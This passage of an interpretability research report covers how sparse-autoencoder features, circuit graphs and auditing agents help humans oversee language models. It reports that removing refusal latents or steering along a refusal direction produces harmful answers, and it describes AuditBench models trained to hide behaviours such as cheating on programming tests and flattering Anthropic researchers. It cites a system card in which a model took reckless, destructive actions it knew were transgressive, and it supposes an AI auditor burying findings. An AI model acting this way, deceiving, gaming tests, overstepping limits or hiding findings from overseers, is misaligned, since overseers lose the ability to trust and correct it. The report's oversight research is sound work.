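Reading much further down the ranking would not have helped either. The difference between refused and answered prompts, measured by Cohen's $d$, averaged 0.53 for the top 50 latents, 0.13 for the top 800 and only 0.01 for ranks 2,401 to 3,200. Removing latents that far down mostly added side effects, and with 3,200 removed the model usually produced incoherent text. But the other latents still matter for other tasks. Removing 1,600 random latents hardly affected refusal but cut the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 70% to 38%. Removing the top 800 barely changed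 the score.

The number 800 may reflect the dictionary more than the model. Luo and colleagues also changed the activations directly along the refusal direction, at the same layer and with the same overall strength. This produced more harmful answers than removing latents (50% against 21% at the highest strength compared). Refusal may therefore be fairly simple inside the model and look spread out only because the SAE divides it among many latents. An overseer could then study one direction instead of 800 labels, but would first have to think to ask about refusal.

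These results seem to conflict with those of Swain and Dutta, who found single features in the smaller Gemma-2-2B that each turned at least 65% of refusals into compliance. The two teams used different models and chose their features differently, but how the answers were judged may also explain some of the difference. When Luo and colleagues removed 1,600 latents from the 2B model, one AI judge rated 48% of the answers as harmful. A second judge, which checked whether each answer fulfilled the request, rated 0.8% as harmful.

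### Backup routes

Most circuit searches, including ACDC, test edges by noising, which means replacing an edge's activation with one from a corrupted prompt. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, show why this test misses backups. They describe three ways in which components can combine to drive another component, $B$:

| Gate | When $B$ is active | Effect of removing one input | Effect of removing both |
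|---|---|---|---|
| AND | Both inputs are active | $B$ stops | $B$ stops |
| OR | Either input is active | Almost none | $B$ stops |
| ADDER | In proportion to the sum of its inputs | $B$ weakens | $B$ weakens further |

Suppose $A_1$ and $A_2$ feed an OR gate $B$. Corrupting $A_1$ changes nothing, because $A_2$ still activates $B$, so ACDC drops $A_1$. Corrupting $A_2$ now has a large effect, so ACDC keeps it. The final circuit reproduces the behaviour and has no spare edges, but it omits the model's second route. The search order determines which route the overseer sees. Gradient-based rankings can miss both, because they score each edge while the other is still in place.

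The opposite test, denoising, starts with the corrupted prompt and restores one activation at a time. Restoring either input to an OR gate reactivates $B$, so this test finds both inputs. It fails on AND gates, where restoring one input does not reactivate the output. Chen and colleagues therefore run both tests and label an edge AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising finds it, and ADDER if both do. The circuits found by the two tests need to be about the same size, or the method mislabels some ADDER edges.

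On three language tasks with GPT-2, the combined circuits reproduced the model's behaviour about as well as noising circuits with the same number of edges. Removing the combined circuits did more damage, which suggests they contained more of the backups.

The combined circuits also varied less between runs. On the task of choosing the right name, with one search method and circuits of 1,000 edges, two noising circuits differed by about 90 more edges on average than two combined circuits did. Some of the disagreement between runs may therefore come from arbitrary choices among backups.

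A missing backup may not matter much to an overseer who only wants to understand the behaviour. Chen and colleagues found that the inputs to an OR gate nearly always have the same function, so reading about one gives a good idea of the other. They also say the benefits of their method are mostly theoretical so far, since the combined circuits are no more faithful. A missing backup is more dangerous for someone who acts on the explanation, for example by disabling the one route it shows and expecting the behaviour to stop.

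Backup neurons also complicate the evidence that the unread features are harmless. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Circuit Discovery* (2025) searches for circuits down to individual neurons and reports that many neurons inside supposedly important components are irrelevant, since the smaller circuits left after pruning still perform the task. But a neuron that takes over only when another fails would also look irrelevant in this test.

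### Rare concepts

An overseer can't find a concept by reading further if the dictionary has no latent for it. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, saw this with Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized commercial model from Anthropic. Their largest dictionary had 34 million latents. The model could list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs. They checked the five most active latents for each name, so they may have missed weaker ones.

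Whether a concept had a latent depended mainly on how often it appeared in the training text. Templeton and colleagues tested 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. In each dictionary, a concept had an even chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of latents that ever became active. Only about 12 million latents in the largest dictionary ever became active, so its threshold was slightly rarer than once in 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion active latents for an even chance of having its own.

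A phrase that triggers misbehaviour could easily be that rare, but the existing latents may still contain the information. Templeton and colleagues point out that a latent for large cities that aren't capitals and another for New York State would together identify New York City. An overseer would have to notice the combination, which is harder than reading one label.

Larger dictionaries may find rare concepts even more slowly than this rule suggests. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) studies features that vary continuously, such as a position on a circle. An SAE can keep reducing its error on such a feature by giving each small part of the circle its own latent. If the feature is common, this can reduce the average error more than learning a rare concept would.

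Suppose one such feature appears on 10% of tokens, and $n$ latents reduce its error to $n^{-0.25}$ times the original. Suppose also that a rare concept appears on one token in a million, and a single latent removes its error completely. The SAE minimizes its total error by giving the common feature about 3,300 latents before giving the rare concept any.

Michaud and colleagues also consider a whole population of continuous features. They assume that the $i$-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and that $n$ latents reduce its error to $n^{-\beta}$. If $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, the number of features that a dictionary of $N$ latents discovers grows only as

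$$D(N) \propto N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.25$, a dictionary ten times as large finds only 6.8 times as many features. In one simulation where only the most common feature was continuous, an SAE with 100 million latents found 3 million features.

It is unclear whether this happens in real models, because nobody knows the true frequencies or shapes of their features. When Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial features that varied in strength as well as position, extra latents soon stopped helping. If real features vary in the same way, the problem may be small.

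Rare concepts can be hard to match to latents in vision models too. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) matches latents to labelled concepts, including features of birds. Purple underparts is a rare concept, and none of the four images retrieved for its match showed a bird with purple underparts.

### What no latent captures

The dictionaries in *Scaling Monosemanticity* explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations, which left up to 35% unexplained. Researchers call this remainder dark matter. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) divides it into three parts: features the SAE has not learned, a dense part that doesn't break down into sparse features, and errors the SAE itself introduces.

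A simple linear formula can predict part of the error from the original activation. The paper's hypothesis is that this part consists mostly of unlearned features and the dense component, while the rest comes mostly from the SAE. The formula predicts a smaller share of the error for wider dictionaries, which supports the hypothesis because wider dictionaries have fewer features left to learn. If the hypothesis is right, some of the error is real content that a better dictionary could label, and some was never in the model.

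A more specialised dictionary can recover some of that content. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) trained SAEs for Gemma-2-9B on clinical text. These SAEs left smaller errors than the general-purpose Gemma Scope dictionaries, and a linear formula could predict less of the remaining error. A developer worried about a particular subject could do the same, but would have to choose the subject in advance.

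In the graphs that Ameisen and colleagues build for single prompts, the missing part appears as error nodes. These affect other nodes but have no inputs or labels, so an overseer can't trace them back. Two scores measure how much of a graph the error nodes account for. As *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) defines them, completeness is the share of the nodes' inputs that comes from the features in the explanation, weighted by influence on the output. Replacement is the share of the influence from prompt to output that flows through those features.

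Replacement is the stricter score, because completeness gives credit for partly explained paths. Ameisen and colleagues report a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61 for a dictionary of 10 million features. By the replacement score, nearly 40% of the influence on the output is unexplained, even before pruning.

### What pruning removes

Pruning adds features that do have labels to the remainder. Ameisen and colleagues first take the size of each edge, ignoring its sign, and scale the inputs to every node so that they sum to 1. If $A$ is the matrix of these shares, the influence of one node on another along all paths is

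$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I.$$

If a feature supplies half the input to a second feature, which supplies 40% of the input to the output, that path contributes 20%. The method ranks nodes by their total influence on the output and keeps the top nodes that together account for about 80% of that influence. It then keeps the edges that account for about 98% of what remains.

Ameisen and colleagues call these thresholds arbitrary and say they chose them by hand to keep the graphs readable. The pipeline in *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* keeps features up to 95% by default. The table shows how much the threshold matters for one prompt, which asks the model to complete an acronym.

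| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |
| 80% | 55 | 0.70 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |

The first 28 extra nodes add 12 points of completeness and the last 99 add only 4, so an overseer has good reason to stop early on an ordinary prompt like this one.

Unusual prompts are more worrying. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malware with scrambled capitals and spelling, and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show what led to the refusal. The dictionary had probably learned few features for such text. An overseer looking for attacks will often read prompts like this, for which the labelled part of the graph explains the least.

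The graphs also leave out what determines which earlier tokens the model attends to. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer "B" to the option labelled B, but not to the fact that 1945 was correct. Including more nodes would not have revealed that connection, because the method takes the attention pattern as given.

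Newer work tries to measure what pruning loses. *DifFRACT* (2026) traces circuits in image-generating diffusion models and keeps every error node in the graph. Its pruning removes about 90% of the edges and more than half of the nodes, and raises the average relative error by about 4 percentage points. *CIRCUS* (2026) prunes the same graph at many thresholds and scores each edge by the share of thresholds at which it survives, so an edge that survives at 20 out of 25 scores 0.8. A low score suggests that an edge appears only because of an arbitrary choice of threshold, although the edge may be real but weak.

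The size of the remainder can itself be useful. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) trains a classifier to check a model's reasoning steps, using the influence of the error nodes as one input. An overseer could check that influence first and spend more time on prompts where it is high.

### Proving that the remainder is irrelevant

In some cases software can prove that the unread part makes no difference. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) do this for image classifiers in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*. Their explanation is a sufficient set of pixels, meaning that if those pixels keep their values, the network's decision stays the same even when all the others change at once, each by up to a fixed amount.

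Checking the guarantee on a full network takes a lot of computing, so the method starts with a simplified version. It merges neurons that behave similarly and replaces each group with a range that covers all its members' possible outputs. The simplified network outputs a range of scores for each class, and the original network's score always lies within that range. If the lowest possible score for the chosen class is above the highest for every other class, the guarantee also holds for the original network.

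One example is a small network with three inputs that chooses class 2. With only the second and third inputs fixed, the simplified network gives class 1 a score between 12 and 28 and class 2 a score between 31 and 59. These ranges don't overlap, so changing the first input can't change the choice. With only the third input fixed, the ranges are 4 to 28 and 17 to 59, which overlap, so they don't show whether the third input is enough to guarantee class 2. Splitting one of the merged neurons narrows the ranges to 8 to 22 and 37 to 55, which no longer overlap, so the third input is enough by itself.

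The full method tests whether each pixel can be dropped, one at a time. If the simplified network can't determine this, the method searches for a change to the image that appears to change the class and tests it on the original network. If the original network's class changes, the pixel stays. Otherwise, the method splits some merged neurons and tests the pixel again. It starts with 10% of the network's neurons and adds another 10% at each refinement.

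Unusually, a coarse version of the network gives a long explanation, and each refinement removes pixels from it, so more computing time leaves the user less to read. The user can stop at any stage and still have a valid guarantee.

Bassan and colleagues compared this with checking the full network every time, using the same time limit for both. The weight counts are calculated from the layer sizes they give.

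| Dataset | Weights in the network | Pixels in the image | Pixels in explanation, with simplification | Pixels in explanation, full network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 400,000 | 784 | 204 | 409 |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 4.2 million | 1,024 | 308 | 449 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 600,000 | 1,024 | 231 | 502 |

On average, the method proved that 70 to 77% of the pixels were irrelevant. With two older methods that rely on sampling, at most 25% of the explanations on any dataset were sufficient, so the pixels they left out could usually change the answer.

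The guarantee covers only one image at a time, and it holds only if each unread pixel changes by at most 0.01, or 0.001 for CIFAR-10, on what is normally a scale from 0 to 1. Raising the limit on MNIST from 0.007 to 0.012 increased the average explanation from 59 pixels to 219. The networks are hundreds of times smaller than even Gemma-2-2B. Bassan and colleagues include a test on medical text, but it uses a small benchmark network, and simplification helps little there.

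A similar proof about a language model's internal features would help an overseer by ruling out the possibility that many small contributions from unread features add up to a different answer. Hadad and colleagues have proved comparable guarantees for circuits, but only in small image networks. Such a proof would not rule out backups, because it would show that the explanation is enough to produce the output without showing that the output depends on it. The proof would also have to be repeated for each new version of the model, because training that rewards a clean top of the list may move content further down.

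## How people and AI auditors use short explanations

An explanation can list the right features and still fail if the reader skips them or draws the wrong conclusion. Economists have studied how readers with limited attention choose what to take in, and other researchers have tested how well people and AI agents judge a model given different amounts of information about it. So far, simple explanations have helped people predict a model's output but have not helped them notice its mistakes.

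### Readers who pay for information

In the theory of rational inattention, people can look at anything but can't use all of it, so they have to choose what to use. *Implications of rational inattention* (Sims, 2003) models this limit as a channel of limited capacity, in Shannon's sense, between what people observe and how they act.

A common version of the theory replaces the limit with a price. In *Solving Dynamic Principal-Agent Problems with a Rationally Inattentive Principal* (2022), a person who sets incentives for others maximises a payoff minus the cost of paying attention, which has the form

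$$E[u] - \lambda\, I(O;A).$$

Here $u$ is the payoff, $O$ is what the person could observe, $A$ is the action they choose and $\lambda$ is the penalty per bit of information. Someone who ignores $O$ incurs no penalty, because their actions then carry no information about it.

Suppose an overseer has to judge whether a model is hiding something, and both answers are equally likely. If the benefit of a correct judgement is twice the effort of taking in one bit of information, the overseer should take in only 0.28 bits, which is enough to be right 80% of the time. If the benefit is four times the effort, the best amount is 0.68 bits, and the overseer is right 94% of the time. It can therefore make sense to stop early even when more information is available.

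The order of an explanation makes no difference in this model because taking in information uses the reader's attention, but finding it does not. The reader can therefore pick the most useful item out of a list of thousands without any extra effort. Real overseers have to search, so a ranking can help them.

### When leaving something out helps

A reader who saves effort may skip information that the decision depends on. Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei (2020), in *Attention Management*, consider a writer who cares only about the quality of the reader's decision, while the reader also cares about effort. They prove that full information is best for every possible decision if and only if there is just one issue to learn about.

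In *Optimal Attention Management* (Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei, 2020), "one issue" means two possible states of the world, so information can only help the reader tell one from the other. With three or more states, the reader also chooses which distinctions to learn, and the writer may prefer different ones.

In their example, a teacher prepares a student for an exam in which the answer to each question is true (1), false (−1) or uncertain (0). The student can answer with any number from −1 to 1 and loses points equal to the squared distance between that number and the right answer. Learning takes effort equal to $\kappa$ times the squared distance between the student's probabilities before and after learning.

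Suppose the three answers are equally likely and $\kappa$ is 0.685. If the teacher reveals everything, the student does best to learn only enough to rule out either "true" or "false". After ruling out "false", for example, the student gives "true" a probability of 2/3 and answers 2/3. The average loss is 0.222.

The teacher can improve on this by presenting one in eight of the true and false questions as uncertain. Ruling out one extreme is then less useful by itself, and it becomes worthwhile for the student to learn exactly what the teacher presented. "True" and "false" are always right and "uncertain" is right 80% of the time, so the average loss falls to 0.083.

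The best policy depends on the cost of attention:

| Cost of attention, $\kappa$ | What the teacher should do |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.5 | Reveal every answer |
| 0.5 to 0.86 | Present some true and false questions as uncertain |
| 0.86 to 1.5 | Present every uncertain question as false (or every one as true) |
| 1.5 to 2 | Present some uncertain questions as true and the rest as false |
| Above 2 | Nothing helps, because the student won't learn anything |

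These thresholds come from Lipnowski and colleagues' formulas, and the comparison with full disclosure is this report's own calculation. The same distortion can do harm if the writer misjudges the reader. A student with a cost of 0.4 would have learned every answer with full disclosure, so the distortion would raise that student's average loss from 0 to 0.083.

The result supports withholding information rather than moving it down a list. In this model, the student can pick out an answer wherever it appears, so the teacher has to remove or blur it. That is hard to accept in oversight because an overseer can't easily tell a helpful omission from a harmful one.

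UCLA Economics' *Designing Disclosure for an Inattentive Audience* summarises a related model in which the sender and the reader want the same thing. The sender gives a firm recommendation in extreme cases, where the stakes are highest, and full details in intermediate ones. This leads the reader to pay more attention to the intermediate cases and make better decisions overall. Under this policy, an overseer would get a recommendation without details in the cases where a wrong recommendation does the most harm.

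A sender with other motives can exploit limited attention. *Attention Manipulation* (2017) considers a firm that must by law disclose its product's hidden defects. The firm may disclose them along with so much irrelevant information that consumers are no better off. An AI developer who had to publish every feature of a model could likewise hide the important features among irrelevant ones, so a disclosure rule might need to cover the order of the information as well as its content.

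### Experiments with people

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model, which multiplies each of an apartment's features by a fixed number, called a coefficient, and adds up the results. The model used either two features or eight. Some participants saw its coefficients and others saw only its predictions. Everyone saw all eight features of each apartment, and the two models made almost identical predictions.

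The first experiment had 1,250 participants. Those who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were the best at guessing what the model would predict, and those who saw all eight coefficients were the worst. The reported test statistics imply that participants' average errors were about 0.9 standard deviations lower in the first group than in the other groups, and about 0.6 higher in the second.

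Seeing the two coefficients did not help participants use the model. On ordinary apartments the model was more accurate than the participants, so they would have benefited from following it. But people who saw the two coefficients followed it no more closely than people who saw only the predictions of the eight-feature model.

Seeing the coefficients also made people worse at correcting a serious mistake by the model. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it greatly overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Participants who saw the coefficients stayed about 0.19 standard deviations closer to the model's price than those who didn't. When Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues repeated the experiment with 750 new participants and lower prices, the gap was about 0.34 standard deviations.

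Participants who had a model estimated the price of a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms less accurately than a comparison group without a model. They probably anchored on the model's price and adjusted too little from it.

The other two experiments suggest how to reduce this problem. In the third, 1,000 people estimated every price before they knew there was a model. Those who later saw the coefficients were better at correcting the model's mistakes than their counterparts in the first two experiments. In the fourth, some participants saw a note that an apartment was unusual, and for them the disadvantage of seeing the coefficients almost disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think people had overlooked the unusual number of bathrooms because the coefficients overloaded them with information.

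An explanation could therefore warn the overseer that the input is unusual before listing any features. In a circuit graph, a large influence from error nodes could trigger the warning. Overseers could also write down their judgement before reading the explanation. Both suggestions go well beyond the evidence, which comes from members of the public judging a model with at most eight features.

People may have trouble with even short lists. The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approaches* (2021) cites a finding that people readily interpret a model that uses at most seven pieces of information. It also cites evidence that a model becomes harder to interpret as it requires more mental operations. The Gemma dictionary described earlier has about 43 active latents on a single token, about six times the seven-item limit.

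Studies of self-reported workload have found little difference between explanations. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), 213 people used one of three explanation formats in a task involving Bayesian optimisation, a method for finding good settings with few trials. Reported workload did not differ significantly between formats. People given rules as explanations rated their own performance at 53 out of 100, compared with 34 without an explanation, and rated the mental demand slightly lower. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) also found similar workloads in five groups, whether participants received a recommendation, evidence, both or neither.

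These ratings don't measure whether people judged better. In Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' first experiment, people reported more confidence in the two-feature model with visible coefficients than in the eight-feature model without them, but they followed both models' predictions equally closely. Nobody seems to have published an experiment on how well people judge a language model after reading its SAE features or circuits.

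### Auditing games

In an auditing game, researchers train a hidden behaviour into a model and challenge others to find it. Marks and colleagues ran one in 2025 with four teams of people and a model that secretly exploited flaws in how its training rewarded it. Three of the four teams found the hidden objective, according to Sheshadri and colleagues. The teams had several kinds of tools, so their success doesn't show how much a ranked list of features contributed. People also can't play the same game twice, because they would already know the answer.

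Sheshadri and colleagues' AuditBench uses AI agents instead, which can start afresh each time. It contains 56 versions of Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests or cheating on programming tests. Some versions were trained on example conversations and others on documents describing the behaviour, and all were trained further not to disclose it.

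The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It could chat with the target and, in most runs, use one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to make ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the audit succeeded if any guess was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran every combination of target and tool 16 times. The table gives some of the results.

| Extra tool | Successful audits |
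|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the target to continue, with varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Conversations in which the target writes the user's next message, with varied prompts | 53.2% |
| Answers that the target has to continue from a given opening, with varied prompts | 51.6% |
| Summaries of 50 test conversations | 30.9% |
| Altering the target's activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

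In the three best tools, another AI model wrote the varied prompts. None of them looks inside the target.

The filtered lists of top SAE features, which came from general-purpose prompts, gave little benefit on any type of target, though they helped in some cases. On one version of the target, the auditor found a bias against AI regulation in only 1 of 16 runs without the SAE features. It found the bias in 8 runs with them, because labels about AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy. With each of two tools that used varied prompts, it found the bias in 15 runs.

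In another case, the list contained the right clue but the auditor didn't use it. The target cheated on programming problems by writing code that produced the expected test answers without solving the problem. One listed feature had a label about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The auditor responded with general questions about puzzles and coding, and never tested for this cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that checking a hypothesis against evidence is easier than thinking of the right hypothesis.

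In a third behaviour, the target gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. None of the tools that use the target's internals helped the auditor find this. General-purpose prompts probably didn't activate the relevant features, in which case no ranking of active features could have revealed them. When the target had to write the user's messages itself, it invented users who worked at Anthropic, and the auditor found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another.

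Internal information could make an audit worse. On targets that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, the five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On targets with the stronger training, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. A developer who tested the tools only on the first kind of target would have overestimated their value.

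AuditBench also allows a rough comparison between ranked features and reading transcripts. The summaries in the table came from Petri, an AI agent that holds test conversations with a model. The auditor received summaries of the 50 most concerning or bizarre of 106 conversations and could open the full transcripts. This helped it notice a model that agreed with users even when they were wrong, which it found in 41 of 64 runs instead of 17. But it found a model with strong concerns about animal welfare in 37 runs instead of 60.

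Auditors that read the summaries questioned the target about a third as often as auditors without them, and half of those that read the summaries used their questions to pursue ideas from them. The short list of worrying transcripts apparently drew attention away from everything else, as the coefficients did for the apartment buyers. Overall, neither the features nor the summaries clearly worked better than ordinary conversation.

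Sheshadri and colleagues did not test a simple probe for one chosen concept, so it is unclear whether an auditor would do better with one well-chosen probe than with a ranked list. Someone would also have to choose the concept before using the probe.

Descriptions in plain English may be easier for an AI auditor to use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave auditing agents their method for turning activations into text and had them investigate a deliberately misaligned model. These agents did better than agents with baseline tools and could succeed even without access to the model's training data.

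### Internal evidence in system cards

Developers report their tests of new models in documents called system cards. In its 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic assesses the model's alignment, cyber abilities and possible welfare. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of third-party notes on that card, Anthropic trained an SAE on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, then used gradients to identify features with a causal effect. The labels on these features include "security bypass", "rootkit/backdoor" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing".

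This evidence can add information missing from a record of the model's actions. Anthropic reports in its card for Claude Mythos 5 that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that its internal state indicates it is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive. An overseer who saw only the actions might have attributed them to a misunderstanding.

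Internal evidence can also show how often something happens. *Overview*, from the same notes on Mythos Preview, reports that the model privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of the transcripts from a behavioural audit. The audit had 2,300 sessions, so if each produced one transcript, a person would have about 670 such transcripts to read.

Anthropic had AI systems do this reading for Claude Mythos 5.2, as the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes. An investigator with interpretability tools goes through each transcript, and a judge scores the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal readings connect the model's awareness that it was being tested to a particular choice it made. 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5.

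The 43% figure is a very short explanation of a large amount of internal evidence, and cheema argues that it leaves out what readers most need. Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how test awareness changes the model's behaviour. An overseer who reads the figure can't tell whether the model behaves better when it suspects a test. If it does, the other safety results would look too good.

### What a person still has to read

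If AI systems can read everything about a model, it may not matter what an explanation presents first. Sheshadri and colleagues' design has 56 targets, 13 tool configurations and 16 runs of each combination, for a total of 11,648 audits. The auditor writes more than 290 million tokens across these audits, which is more than any team of people could do.

Language model agents can also help write explanations. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, built an agent that observes each component of a circuit, forms a hypothesis about what it does and tests it by intervening on the circuit. They evaluated the agent with four different language models on 84 partly artificial circuits, which had 163 labelled components in total. All four models produced useful explanations, but none was best at everything. Because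 these circuits have only about two labelled components each, the results are weak evidence of how the agent would perform on graphs with thousands of nodes. The method also worked on an arithmetic circuit in Llama-3-8B.

But AI readers also have limits. Listing fifty features per token produces 1,000 entries for a 20-token prompt and 50,000 for fifty such prompts. Sheshadri and colleagues found raw output of this kind too long and noisy for their auditor and needed several rounds of filtering to make it usable. They expect the choice of format to matter less as agents become more capable. Haiku 4.5 is far from the strongest model now available, so its failures may already overstate the problem.

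A more capable reader would still have to report to someone. If a person makes the final decision, the AI auditor is like the teacher in Lipnowski and colleagues' example, and the person is like the student with limited attention. The auditor has to choose what to include and what to put first, and it may choose badly by accident. An auditor with goals of its own could also bury the important finding, as the firm in *Attention Manipulation* does.

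An AI auditor can limit this risk by reporting a few specific hypotheses, each with an experiment that the person can repeat. The person then checks the hypotheses, which is easier than the AI's job of working out what to check. Khan and colleagues' agent already tests its hypotheses by intervention, so its reports could include those tests. But the person can't check a hypothesis that the auditor missed or deliberately left out.

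AuditBench's ten guesses are a short list of this kind. Its success rates count a right answer anywhere in the list, so a rate of 58% means that a person who checked all ten guesses could find the right answer 58% of the time. The published rates don't measure how often the right answer is among the first three, which is what matters to someone with time to check only three.
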